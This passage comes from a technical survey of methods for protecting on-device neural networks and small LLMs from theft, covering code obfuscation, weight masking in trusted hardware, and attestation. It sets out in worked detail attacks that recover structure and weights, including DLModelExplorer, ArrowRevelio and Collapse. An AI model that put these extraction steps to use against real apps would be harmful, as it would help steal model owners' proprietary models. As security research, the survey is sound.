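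A cleverer thief could try to undo the protection by using the obfuscated model as a teacher for a deeper network that learns better. Xu and colleagues discuss this attack but didn't test it. They say it would be hard because the thief would need a powerful network design and good training data. Neither is hard to get now, since good designs are public and distillation needs suitable pictures but no labels.

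The argument for DeepObfuscation is much stronger against structure piracy. Analysis can't recover the original layers from the shipped model, because the model doesn't contain that information. A competitor still gets the shallow design, which is fast and accurate, but might not be able to train it to the same accuracy without the deep network as a teacher.

### Disguising the model file

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, kept the original network and changed how it looks. Their tool alters a .tflite file and the LiteRT engine together, so that the two still work as a pair but the file means little on its own. It uses five disguises:

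- *Renaming.* Every layer gets its own random name. In ten test models, 510 layers had been sharing 50 type names, such as Conv2D. Afterwards there were 510 meaningless ones.
- *Hidden parameters.* The weights and layer settings move from the file into the engine's compiled code.
- *False sizes.* The file lists wrong dimensions for the layers' outputs, and the altered engine ignores them.
- *False shortcuts.* The file lists connections that the engine never uses.
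- *Extra layers.* The file includes layers that have no effect on the result.

The toy network's file might then show five layers with names like "Tozwyu", all apparently the same size, with several misleading connections and none of the 197 parameters, though the network still gives exactly the same answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested ten models against three conversion tools, a parser that reads a model's data structures, and an attack that looks for a similar public model. Each worked on at least eight of the models when they were unprotected, but none worked on any model once all five disguises were applied.

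That is a weak test. Renaming alone stopped all three converters and the parser, which suggests that they failed because they didn't recognize a layer name. Someone who understands the renaming can modify a tool to handle such names. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could reverse engineer the altered engine, but expected this to take a lot of manual work.

### Reading the disguised model while it runs

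Some of the same researchers soon automated the work. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) built DLModelExplorer, an attack tool that inserts its own code into the running engine, a technique called *instrumentation*.

The engine finds the code for each layer by name, so the random name in the file leads to the function that computes the layer. Inside that function, the engine assembles the weights with a standard routine whose source code is public. DLModelExplorer adds a few instructions to this routine to save a copy of every array of weights.

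To find the extra layers, the tool makes one layer at a time copy its input to its output and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the layer was fake. The tool then works out what each real layer does. For layers with weights, the sizes of the input, output and weights are usually enough to identify the operation. For the others, such as ReLU, the tool feeds the recorded input to each known operation until one produces the recorded output. False sizes don't prevent this, because the actual data have the true sizes.

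On the same ten models, DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the weight arrays and correctly identified the type of 98.39% of the layers. It distinguished real layers from fake ones with 99.89% accuracy. Each model took 5 to 20 minutes.

### DynaMO and the trouble with counting weights

ModelObfuscator failed because the engine had to restore the true weights before using them. DynaMO, the defence the same paper proposes, never restores them. It multiplies one layer's weights and biases by a random number $a$ and divides the weights of a later layer by $a$, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. With $a=0.5$, for example, a weight of 0.54 followed by a weight of 2 becomes 0.27 followed by 4. An attacker who copies the arrays gets these altered numbers.

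The model now also needs the extra layers to compute its answer. For example, one of them can multiply its input by $1/a$ to correct an earlier layer. Disabling it changes the model's answer, so it looks like a genuine layer.

An ordinary ReLU doesn't interfere with the scaling, but many phone networks use ReLU6, which also lowers every value above 6 to 6. If the true value is 4 and $a$ is 2, the scaled value of 8 becomes 6, and dividing by 2 gives 3 instead of 4. DynaMO therefore uses an $a$ between 0 and 1. With $a=0.5$, a true value of 4 is scaled to 2, which ReLU6 leaves unchanged, and the correcting layer restores it to 4. But a true value of 8, which ReLU6 should lower to 6, is scaled to 4 and stays below the limit, so the correcting layer has to apply the limit again.

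Against DynaMO, DLModelExplorer recovered only 52.52% of the weight arrays and found 0.5% of the extra layers. It identified the type of 57.60% of the layers it classified as real.

This improvement is weaker evidence of protection against theft than it seems. Zhou and colleagues count an array as recovered only if every weight is within 0.0001 of the original. An array in which every weight is half the original value therefore counts as a failure, even though it is usable. The scaled network, with its correcting layers, gives the same answers as the original apart from tiny rounding errors, so a thief who copies all of it has a working model and can start fine-tuning.

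DLModelExplorer was also the wrong attacker for this test because it was designed before the defence. An attacker who knew how DynaMO works would look for layers whose output is a fixed multiple of their input, apart from any ReLU, and fold that multiple into the next layer. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can tell which weights have changed without knowing the originals. That may be right, but an attacker doesn't need to identify the changed weights to steal the parameters.

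### Getting rid of the model file

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2024), in *Model-less Is the Best Model*, tried removing the model file altogether. Their tool, CustomDLCoder, turns a .tflite model into a C++ program that does only what that model needs. It extracts the relevant code from the engine, leaving out everything meant for other processors or number formats, and joins the parts in the right order. Some settings depend on the state of the device and don't appear in the file, so the tool tries possible values until the new program agrees with the original on 100 random inputs.

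Unusually, this defence also improves performance. Across 11 models, including the small language model GPT-2, inference time fell by an average of 21.8% on a workstation and 24.3% on a phone. Memory use fell by an average of 68.8% on the workstation and 36.0% on the phone.

The evidence for security is weaker. Zhou and colleagues tested the programs against converters, file parsers, a search for similar public models and a keyword search of the app. Most of these attacks need a model file, so they could hardly succeed against a program without one. An attacker who knew about CustomDLCoder would treat the program as a compiled network and try to decompile it. Existing decompilers are built for the output of other compilers, but these programs consist of pieces of an open-source library. An attacker can compile that library and compare the result with the unknown code. Zhou and colleagues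 recommend that the owner also obfuscate the C++ code.

### Why ordinary obfuscators fail on compiled networks

In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested four general-purpose code obfuscators, a kind of tool commercial software has used for decades, on six compiled networks. Their attack still recovered the type and settings of 98.5% of the operators (the compiler's representation of the layers).

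Like BTD, the attack runs each function and records its instructions. It stops when the first number of the output is complete, then works backwards from that number and discards every instruction that didn't contribute to it. The remaining instructions give a formula that identifies the layer.

Many obfuscators add fake branches that depend on conditions which are always false but hard to recognise as such. These conditions often rest on facts about whole numbers, for instance that $x^2+x$ is always even, whereas networks that the owner hasn't quantised mostly compute with decimals. The same problem affects tools that rewrite arithmetic. They can turn 5 + 3 into

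$$(5 \oplus 3) + 2\,(5 \wedge 3) = 6 + 2\times 1 = 8$$

where $\oplus$ and $\wedge$ compare the binary digits of the two numbers, but the trick needs whole numbers. In a compiled network it can hide the calculation of memory addresses, which an attacker can simply observe.

### FlatD

*FlatD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, adapts an older technique called *control-flow flattening*, which cuts a function into small pieces and places them side by side. Code called the dispatcher runs one piece, then uses a stored number to select the next. This hides the nested loops that decompilers rely on to recognise layers.

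Ordinary flattening is easy to reverse. If the first piece stores either a 1 or a 5, piece 1 or piece 5 comes next, and an attacker can use such clues to rebuild the loops without running the program. FlatD mixes each number with a secret value that the program computes only when it runs, then passes the result through a one-way function. It also copies the dispatcher into every piece, so the code no longer returns to one central point.

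Three of FlatD's five authors had built the LibSteal attack, and the team tested the defence against LibSteal and BTD. The test programs were a small digit reader and VGG16, compiled with different settings. Without protection, both attacks identified every layer type. With FlatD, BTD identified between 38% and 65% of them, and LibSteal identified 25% for the digit reader and 9% for VGG16. With ordinary flattening, BTD still identified more than 91%. Ordinary flattening also stopped MobileNet from giving any correct answers, while FlatD changed no answers.

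FlatD hides only what the layers do. Zhang and colleagues say it leaves the connections, layer settings and weights unprotected. They also suggest a way to make the program crash if an attacker tampers with it, but had not built it. Such a defence would be needed because flattening does little against someone who records the program as it runs. Zhong and colleagues point out that the dispatcher takes no part in the arithmetic, so working backwards from an output removes it.

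### NeuroShield

Zhong and colleagues designed NeuroShield to disrupt the steps of attacks that record a model's calculations. It merges several layers into one function, so an attacker who isolates a function no longer gets a single layer with a simple formula. It also inserts fake operators behind conditions on the network's internal values. In a trained network these values stay within certain limits, so a condition such as "is this above 1,000?" may never be true in practice, although nothing in the code shows this. Finally, it reorders the arithmetic to spread the work evenly over all the outputs, so an attacker can no longer record one short, complete calculation and stop.

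Existing attacks recovered 3.03% of the operators in three protected vision networks, but 47.18% in three protected language models (FastText, ALBERT and ESM), all much smaller than the chatbots that now run on phones. The weaker protection for language models may not matter much to an owner whose model follows a public design, since hiding its operators would protect little. An owner with a novel language model, however, would still expose almost half of its operators.

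### Costs, and who did the attacking

| Protection | Cost to the owner | Attacks in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepObfuscation | Two more rounds of training; no slowdown | Ordinary fine-tuning; no attempt to undo the protection |
| ModelObfuscator | About 1% more time, 20% more memory, 3 to 60 MB added to the app | Existing tools; later DLModelExplorer, which was built to defeat it |
| DynaMO | 1% more time on a phone and 4% on a workstation; 28% more memory | DLModelExplorer, without changes |
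| CustomDLCoder | None at run time | Existing parsers and search tools |
| FlatD | 34% to 180% more time; layer code 13% to 22% larger | BTD and LibSteal |
| NeuroShield | 7.8% to 36.1% more time | Existing attacks on compiled networks |

ModelObfuscator lost almost all of its protection against an attack designed with knowledge of how it works. General-purpose obfuscators did no better against an attack that took them into account. The other figures in this section come from attackers who had no chance to adapt to the defense, so they are best read as upper limits on the protection.

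FlatD's overhead is the hardest to justify. Xception, an image network, took almost three times as long to run with it, which would be too slow for most features that have to respond immediately. ModelObfuscator's main drawback is that it makes the app larger, because the engine needs a separate copy of the code for every layer that the tool renames.

### Disguised parts must still produce the right answer

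Huang and colleagues identify a limit shared by all such disguises. However the owner changes the structure and weights, they must still combine into the original function whenever a lawful user runs the model, and someone who observes the run can recover the structure and weights.

The toy network takes in 36 pixel values and outputs two scores. To compute those scores, the processor must carry out multiplications equivalent to the original 458, whatever the layers are called and however the code jumps around. An attacker who records every step can work backward from the two scores and keep only the steps that affected them. This removes false shortcuts, because no data passed through them, and fake branches, because they never ran. The remaining steps may include scaled weights or merged layers, but together they form a complete working network.

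Making the recording harder is still worthwhile. A full record of one large layer can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and NeuroShield's reordering makes it harder for an attacker to rely on a small part of that record. DLModelExplorer was built to defeat ModelObfuscator and needed only 5 to 20 minutes per model. NeuroShield would probably take longer to defeat, but its published tests used existing attacks, so they don't show how long an attacker who knows how it works would need.

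DeepObfuscation avoids this problem for the design, because the device runs a shallow network that imitates the original. An attacker who records that network, or holds a probe over the chip that runs it, learns only the imitation's structure. With the other methods, the processor still does the original network's work in much the same order. Zhou and colleagues note that a model protected by DynaMO uses memory and processor time in a similar pattern to the unprotected one, so a side channel might reveal the design even if the attacker never looks at the code.

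## Making copied weights useless without a secret

An owner who can't stop attackers from copying a model's weights can still try to make the copy useless by shipping wrong or incomplete weights that give correct answers only when the device has a secret. This is meant to prevent theft of the parameters, and it mostly leaves the structure visible. How well it works depends on where the owner keeps the secret and how much a thief can work out without it.

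### Binding a model to its app

MMGuard, a protection for Android apps, binds a model to the app that ships it, so the model doesn't work in a rival's app. Huang and colleagues class this approach as *model authorisation*. An owner could, for example, scale the weights by numbers that the app computes from its own digital signature. A rival's app has a different signature and would compute the wrong numbers.

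This stops a competitor who copies only the file. A man-at-the-end attacker also has the original app, which contains everything needed to undo the scaling. The attacker can run the app and capture the correct weights from memory, as ModelXtractor does with encrypted models, or leave the model in place and call it through the app, as DeMistify does. To keep the secret from this attacker, the owner has to put it inside a TEE that never releases the corrected weights to the ordinary processor.

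### Withholding a few weights

NNSplitter (2023) ships a model in which about 0.002% of the weights are wrong and keeps the true values in the TEE. That is about 220 weights in a network of 11 million. Changing so few weights cut an image classifier's accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

Suppose the owner adds 40 to the toy network's weight of 0.54 and gives the ordinary processor only the sum, 40.54. For an input of 2, the ordinary processor computes 2 × 40.54 = 81.08. The TEE, which stores the 40, subtracts 2 × 40 = 80 and gets the correct 1.08.

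Directly fine-tuning a stolen copy whose weights have been altered in this way does not repair it. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* tested this for a thief with less than 1% of the training data. Over ten combinations of model and task, the fine-tuned copies averaged 39.61% accuracy, while guessing would have scored about 40%. The thief would have done better without the copies, since fine-tuning the public models from which the owners had started, with the same data, gave 62.51%.

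A thief does much better by finding the wrong weights first. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that computes gradients on a small data set, looks for weights with anomalous gradients, and fine-tunes only those. A thief who knows which public model the owner started from can use an even simpler method. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so if a weight is 0.52 in the public model and 40.54 in the copy, the copy's value is probably false. The thief can replace it with 0.52 and fine-tune from there. Collapse, the attack in the paper on the security boundary, repairs copies this way, and its repaired copies averaged 90.54% accuracy, almost as high as unprotected models.

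NNSplitter may protect a model better if its owner trained it from scratch, because the thief then has no public weights to compare against. The gradient-based attack is still possible, but the published results for language models all concern fine-tuned public models.

### Masked weights

*MirageNet* (2026) divides weight obfuscation into partial and full-weight schemes. NNSplitter changes only a few weights, while most of its successors change all of them. These successors use *masked weights*, which the TEE creates with a secret transformation before releasing them. A fast, untrusted processor, usually the graphics chip, multiplies each input by the masked weights, and the TEE corrects the result. The TEE also performs the lighter operations between these multiplications, such as activation functions. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 66% of a language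 model's computation to multiplications by weights and less than 8% to the lighter operations.

Let $X$ be the input and $W$ a layer's weights. The safest mask is an array $R$ of random numbers, as large as $W$, which the TEE adds to the weights. The correction is then

$$X(W+R)-XR=XW$$

The released array looks like noise, but to correct the result the TEE has to compute $XR$. Because $R$ has as many entries as $W$, this takes as much work as computing $XW$, so handing the multiplication to another processor saves the TEE no work. Xiong and colleagues estimate that such *dense* masks for a language model with 7 billion parameters would also fill several gigabytes of memory, while the TEEs in small devices typically have at most 128 MB.

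A useful mask therefore needs a regular form, so that correcting for it takes little computation. Published schemes use four such forms. The table shows the computation each one needs for one row of input and a 768 by 768 array of weights, where the full multiplication takes 589,824 steps. The times come from the paper on the security boundary, whose prototype processed 768 rows at once.

| Mask | What the TEE does to the weights | How the TEE corrects the result | Multiplications or divisions per row | Measured correction time |
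|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, $S$ | Adds numbers to a few entries | Subtracts $XS$ | 5,898 if 1% of entries change | 7.4 ms |
| Low-rank, $L$ | Adds the product of two thin arrays | Multiplies by each thin array in turn and subtracts | 3,072 at rank 2 | 5.9 ms |
| Column permutation, $P$ | Shuffles the columns | Puts the results back in order | None | 4.1 ms |
| Column scaling, $D$ | Multiplies each column by its own number | Divides each result by that number | 768 | 0.9 ms |

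The graphics chip did the multiplication in only about a quarter of a millisecond, so even a correction that needs little computation takes longer than the multiplication. Masking saves time only compared with doing the whole multiplication in a TEE.

An owner can stack these masks, but stacking them in a different order or using one twice adds nothing new. Two sparse masks add up to a sparse mask, and two low-rank masks to another of low rank. Scaling two columns by 2 and 5 and then swapping them gives the same array as swapping them first and scaling by 5 and 2. Every cheap combination of the four masks can therefore take the form

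$$\widetilde W=(W+S+L)\,D\,P$$

where $\widetilde W$ is what the untrusted processor sees. The TEE recovers the true result by undoing the shuffle, dividing by the scales, and subtracting $XS$ and $XL$.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and use only the last two masks. The owner scales the columns by 2 and 5 and then swaps them:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&10\\6&20\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}10&2\\20&6\end{pmatrix}=\widetilde W$$

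For the input [1, 1], the untrusted processor returns [30, 8]. The TEE swaps the two numbers, divides them by 2 and 5, and gets [4, 6], which is what the original weights would have given.

### Hiding the inputs as well

Masking the weights isn't enough if the attacker can see a layer's true inputs and outputs. In the example, the inputs [1, 0] and [0, 1] have the outputs [1, 2] and [3, 4], which are the two rows of $W$. The TEE therefore also has to disguise the numbers that it sends out. *ShadowNet* (2020) adds a random mask $M$ to a layer's input and subtracts its effect afterwards:

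$$(X+M)W-MW=XW$$

This raises the same problem as the dense mask, because computing $MW$ is as much work as computing $XW$. But the TEE can choose $M$ before the user enters anything, so it can compute $MW$ in advance. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the time this saves on LLaMA-3 8B, a public language model, which they protected following the design of TransLinkGuard, a 2024 scheme that shuffles the weights. After a 128-token prompt, the model took 187 seconds to produce its first word with fresh noise for every input and 3.61 seconds with precomputed noise.

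To save memory, the TEE stores only a few noise vectors, perhaps ten, and combines them in new random proportions each time. Saini and colleagues showed that this shortcut reveals the secret. If the TEE stores a single vector, which is (1, 2, 2) after shuffling, an attacker can ask it to mask an input of zeros twice. The attacker might see (3, 6, 6) and then (5, 10, 10), and learns that the noise is always a multiple of (1, 2, 2). Next the attacker submits (1, 0, 0) and sees (3, 7, 6). The noise must have been (3, 6, 6), so the shuffle moved the 1 from the first position to the second. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole shuffle, and therefore the order of the true weights.

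With ten stored vectors, the attacker needs a few more samples and a little linear algebra. Recovering the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack needs no public model for comparison. Saini and colleagues ran it on their own simulation of the protocol and assumed that the attacker can call the TEE's masking function directly with any input. Someone who controls all the software outside the TEE may well be able to do that.

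Storing more vectors would force the attacker to collect more samples, but memory limits how many a TEE can hold. For LLaMA-3 8B and a 128 MB TEE, Saini and colleagues put the maximum at about 56. An attacker doesn't need to know the number in advance, because once they have enough samples, further samples add no new directions.

### ArrowMatch and the directions of columns

Several well-known schemes used only shuffling or scaling. TransLinkGuard shuffles, while SOTER (2022) multiplies each protected operation by a secret number that it changes from time to time. TSQP (2025), designed for quantised networks, trains the released weights to look unlike the originals and keeps in the TEE the scales that turn integers back into decimals.

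Wang and colleagues noticed that these masks preserve the direction of each column of weights, if the column is pictured as an arrow. Scaling changes the arrow's length and shuffling changes its place in the array, but the ratios between the column's numbers stay the same. In the example, the second number is twice the first in both the masked column (10, 20) and the original (2, 4), and three times the first in both (2, 6) and (1, 3).

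The columns' directions help the attacker when the owner has fine-tuned a public model, because fine-tuning barely changes them. Suppose that the public model's columns are (1, 2.9) and (2.1, 4), with ratios of 2.9 and 1.9. The attacker matches the exposed column (2, 6), whose ratio is 3, with the first of these, and (10, 20), whose ratio is 2, with the second, which undoes the shuffle. The exposed column (10, 20) is 4.95 times as long as its public counterpart, so the attacker divides it by 4.95 and gets (2.02, 4.04), which is close to the true column, (2, 4).

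Real columns have hundreds of numbers, which makes it easier to match a fine-tuned column to its public original. With 768 numbers per column, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) of two unrelated columns is typically within about 0.04 of zero, whereas that of a fine-tuned column and its original is close to 1.

The attack, ArrowMatch, finds the matching columns in this way and then adjusts their lengths by fine-tuning on less than 1% of the training data, labelled by the protected model. Wang and colleagues tried it on versions of BERT, GPT-2 and ViT under five protection schemes. Its surrogates were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those of a black-box attack, compared with 1.70 times for a thief who had the unprotected weights, so shuffling and scaling had given almost no protection.

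### ArrowCloak and how it fell

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that turns the arrows before shuffling them. The TEE forms one secret vector $v$ from the columns of the layer and adds a different multiple of it to each scaled column:

$$\bar w_i=p_i\,w_i+q_i\,v$$

Here $w_i$ is the original column, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers. In the example, let $v$ be the sum of the two columns, (3, 7), and keep the scales 2 and 5. With multiples of −1 and −4, the columns become

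$$(2,6)-(3,7)=(-1,-1),\qquad (10,20)-4\,(3,7)=(-2,-8)$$

Their ratios are 1 and 4, so an attacker who compares them with the public ratios of 2.9 and 1.9 will match the wrong columns. If we ignore the shuffle, the untrusted processor returns −2 and −10 for the input [1, 1]. The TEE computes 1 × 3 + 1 × 7 = 10 and uses it to remove the mask: −2 + 10 = 8 and −10 + 4 × 10 = 30. Dividing by 2 and 5 gives [4, 6] again.

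ArrowCloak made ArrowMatch little more effective than a black-box attack. Wang and colleagues argued that undoing ArrowCloak amounts to *learning with errors*, the problem of solving a large system of equations whose answers contain small random errors. Many modern encryption methods rely on this problem being hard.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that this argument fails. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as learning with errors is to solve requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Wang and colleagues had shown only that breaking ArrowCloak can be written in a similar form. Their conversion to whole numbers also makes the equations false. For example, multiplying each number in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by 100 gives 50 × 40 = 20, but 50 × 40 is 2,000.

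Liu, Ouyang and colleagues also broke the scheme itself. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, relies on every column in a layer containing some multiple of the same vector $v$. With hundreds of columns, the attacker can find this shared direction using singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the direction in which the columns vary most. In the tests, the result was within 0.032 degrees of $v$. The attacker removes the component along this direction from both the masked and the public columns. In a layer with 768 numbers per column, that leaves 767 dimensions for comparing arrows, so matching works again. The attacker then works out how much of $v$ each masked column contains and subtracts it.

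ArrowRevelio needs one masked copy and the public model, but no queries or training data. It matched at least 99.92% of the columns in six tests. For three classifiers, the recovered models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs. The attack took about 11.5 seconds on BERT.

The thief needs the exact public model the owner started from. When Liu, Ouyang and colleagues used a separately trained version of GPT-2 instead, ArrowRevelio matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the recovered model scored 51.83% on a task with two possible answers. However, the thief can easily identify the right version by checking which candidate's columns match clearly.

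An obvious fix is to use more than one shared vector, which raises the rank of the mask. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues tried this on BERT. The last column compares the TEE's extra arithmetic with the arithmetic it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

| Shared vectors | Columns matched | Answers that agree with the original | TEE arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
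| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so a stolen copy with 48.05% agreement is useless. But at that point the TEE does as much arithmetic as if it did the multiplications itself. The weaker copies in the middle rows might also improve if the thief fine-tuned them on a little data, but ArrowRevelio doesn't fine-tune them.

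### LoRO and Collapse

Xiong and colleagues took a different approach from ArrowCloak with LoRO, which adds a low-rank mask to the weights and leaves the columns in place. The mask changes every weight, as a dense mask would, but the TEE stores only the mask's thin factors and reuses the same few for all layers. This reduces the memory needed from gigabytes to megabytes. Inference took 1.49 times as long with LoRO and 112 times as long entirely inside the TEE. Xiong and colleagues' own attack reached at least 3.37 times the accuracy of a black-box attack when used against earlier schemes, but only 0.94 times the black-box accuracy when used against LoRO.

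Collapse, published in September 2026 by Hanyi Zhou and five colleagues, attacks the general form $(W+S+L)DP$, which covers all these schemes. It assumes that the owner changes the secret regularly, as several schemes do to stop attackers from studying one secret for long. Each change replaces the low-rank mask, the scales and the shuffle but keeps the same sparse mask. The attacker records the masked weights after each change. The attack has three stages.

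1. *Line up the columns.* The attacker takes, say, 32 columns from each of two recordings and counts how many independent directions they contain. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns and each low-rank mask has rank 2, the answer is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36. If the sets share only 31 originals, it is 37. The attacker exchanges columns until the count falls to 36, then removes them in pairs to find out which belongs to which.
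2. *Remove the low-rank masks.* Two groups of different columns from the same pair of recordings have nothing in common except the directions of the masks. The attacker finds these shared directions for two pairs of recordings, which makes four recordings in all. A system of equations for each column then shows how much of it is mask.
3. *Compare with the public model.* What remains is the original weights with scaled, shuffled columns and a few false entries. The attacker undoes the shuffle by matching directions, as ArrowMatch does, and estimates the scales from the columns' lengths. Where an entry is far from its public counterpart, the attacker replaces it with the public value. Fine-tuning removes most of the remaining errors.

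In a test on BERT with all four masks in place, each stage of the attack worked almost perfectly. For example, it lined up every column and found more than 99% of the false entries. The next table gives average accuracies over ten combinations of model and task, with networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

| Protection | What the untrusted processor sees | Accuracy of the thief's model |
|---|---|---|
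| NNSplitter | $W+S$ | 90.54% |
| LoRO | $W+L$ | 90.63% |
| TSQP | $WD$ | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | $WP$ | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | $(W+L)DP$ | 90.33% |
| All four masks | $(W+S+L)DP$ | 89.97% |
| No protection (white-box) | $W$ | 91.11% |
| Perfect protection (black-box) | Nothing | 62.51% |

The last two rows are the upper and lower bounds, and Collapse closes 96% to 98% of the gap between them. Stacking all four masks lowered the thief's score by about half a percentage point. These figures come from a single run of each experiment. All the tasks are classification, so the results don't show how well a stolen chatbot would write. The tests covered only how each scheme alters its weights, not the complete systems.

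### What the attacks assume

Collapse depends on three conditions. The owner must have fine-tuned a public model that the thief can identify and download. The thief must record several differently masked versions of the weights, at least four if there is a changing low-rank mask. The thief also needs labelled examples amounting to up to 1% of the training set.

The last two conditions are easy for a man-at-the-end attacker to meet. The device produces a new version whenever the TEE changes the secret. For SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, 1% is about 670 examples, and the thief can have the app label them. An owner can most easily block the thief by training a private model from scratch instead of starting from a public one, but few app developers can afford that. An owner could also train a public model so heavily that the directions of its columns change,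 though nobody has shown how much training that would take.

Other attacks manage without some of these conditions:

| Attack | Public model | Masked versions | Labelled data | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch | Yes | One | Under 1% | Shuffling and scaling |
| ArrowRevelio | Yes, the exact one | One | None | ArrowCloak |
| Collapse | Yes | At least four for changing low-rank masks | Up to 1% | Every combination of the four masks |
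| Attack by Saini and colleagues | No | One, plus direct calls to the TEE | None | Shuffling with reused noise |

Changing the secret more often, though normally good practice, can help a thief who uses Collapse, because each change provides another version to compare. Never changing it would still leave the owner exposed to ArrowMatch or ArrowRevelio, which need only one version.

### A repair that mixes columns and rows

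Collapse works because every exposed column is still a disguised copy of one original column. Its designers therefore propose two further masks. One makes each exposed column a mixture of two original columns. In the small example, the owner might release the sum of the two columns, (3, 7), and the first column plus twice the second, (5, 11). For the input [1, 1], the untrusted processor returns [10, 16]. The TEE recovers the true outputs, 4 and 6, by computing 2 × 10 − 16 and 16 − 10.

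Mixing columns alone is probably not enough. Each exposed column is a linear combination of two original columns, and a layer with 768 columns has only 294,528 such pairs, so a thief with the public model could try them all. The other mask mixes the rows in the same way, and the TEE mixes the input to match so that the result stays correct.

Against the combination, Collapse averaged 62.23%, about the same as an attack without the masked weights, but results varied considerably. On CIFAR-100, the thief's model reached only 78% of the black-box accuracy, so using the masked weights made the attack less accurate. For a small Qwen model on SST-2, Collapse scored 66.94%, compared with 51.17% for the black-box attack and 94.14% for the unprotected model. It closed more than a third of the gap between those two, though with so few runs this may be partly chance.

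The repair was no slower than ArrowCloak. In the prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with the new masks and 923 with ArrowCloak. The graphics chip was busy for only about 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and the rest of the time was spent masking, correcting and moving data. The prototype ran in Python and passed data through sockets, so a product would be faster, but BERT has 12 such blocks and phones now run much larger models.

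*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* warns that its tests didn't adapt the Collapse attack to the new masks. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack that had inspired it, but an attack designed for it broke it within about a year.

### Heavier masks

GroupCover (2024) had already mixed columns more thoroughly. It divides them into groups and multiplies each group by a secret array, so no exposed column keeps its original direction. The TEE has to do more work as a result, because with $k$ groups the correction takes about $1/k$ of the full multiplication, and $k$ is small. GroupCover groups columns by how close they are to one another. Collapse points out that a thief could use the public model to guess which columns belong together, but doesn't test this.

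ShadowNet shuffles and scales its weights and also adds a dense mask to them. To avoid computing the mask's effect in the TEE, it has the untrusted processor do part of that work, which gives the attacker information about the mask.

Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that existing schemes are either secure but slow, because they call the TEE so often, or fast but insecure. Recent attempts at stronger masking run on servers. *Maverick* (2026) tested MOSAIC, a masking scheme from July 2026, and found that its masked weights took up about 290 GB and needed three untrusted server graphics cards besides a trusted one. Generating each word or part of a word took 479 milliseconds on the untrusted cards. No phone has that much memory, so a model owner who wants stronger protection on a phone has to keep more of the model inside isolated hardware.

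## Running the model inside isolated hardware

A TEE protects weights only if the owner can get them into it without exposing them on the way. The owner therefore ships the model encrypted and releases the key only to a device that can show which code its TEE is running. This check is known as *remote attestation*, and it usually works like this:

1. The device computes a hash of the code in the TEE, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one instruction changes.
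2. The owner's server sends the device a random number $r$.
3. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. It keeps the private one and signs the public one together with the hash and the random number:

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{a}\big(H(\text{code}),\ r,\ k_{\text{public}}\big)$$

4. The signing key $a$ belongs to the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it. The server checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved code, and checks that $r$ is the number it has just sent, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer.
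5. The server encrypts the model's key with $k_{\text{public}}$ and sends it. Only the TEE can decrypt it.

If an attacker changes the code to copy out the weights, the hash changes too, and the attacker gets no key. Offline Model Guard, a design that Huang and colleagues describe, attests the TEE this way before the owner even delivers the encrypted model.

The phone doesn't have to repeat this for every use. In *TZ-LLM*, the phone stores the model's key encrypted with a second key that the hardware reserves for the TEE. The TEE's own small operating system decrypts the model's key and gives it only to the program that runs the language model.

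### Little memory and no accelerator

*Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) proposed running proprietary models in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on users' devices, and noted that operations there are typically orders of magnitude slower. On phones, the slowdown comes mainly from a shortage of secure memory and the lack of an accelerator.

Manufacturers designed TrustZone for small jobs such as guarding keys. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on two boards, which had 32 and 64 MB of secure memory. A language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights needs about 7.5 GB, roughly 120 times the larger figure.

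Enlarging the secure memory is difficult because TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions, typically eight. On a device that has been running for a while, free memory is scattered in small pieces. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 6.44 seconds to clear 8 GB in one stretch, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary request of that size. Reserving the memory permanently would avoid the wait but leave other apps short of memory. When the TEE reserved 8 GB of a 16 GB board's memory, a database on the same board handled 43% fewer transactions per second.

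An 8-billion-parameter model took 30 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) without the neural processor (NPU), and about two seconds with it. But according to Wu and colleagues, existing phones always assign the NPU to the ordinary operating system. *TZ-LLM* estimates that the driver for one common NPU and the code it depends on total more than 60,000 lines. Moving all of it into the TEE would add many places for a bug that could expose the TEE's secrets.

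### Shielding a few layers

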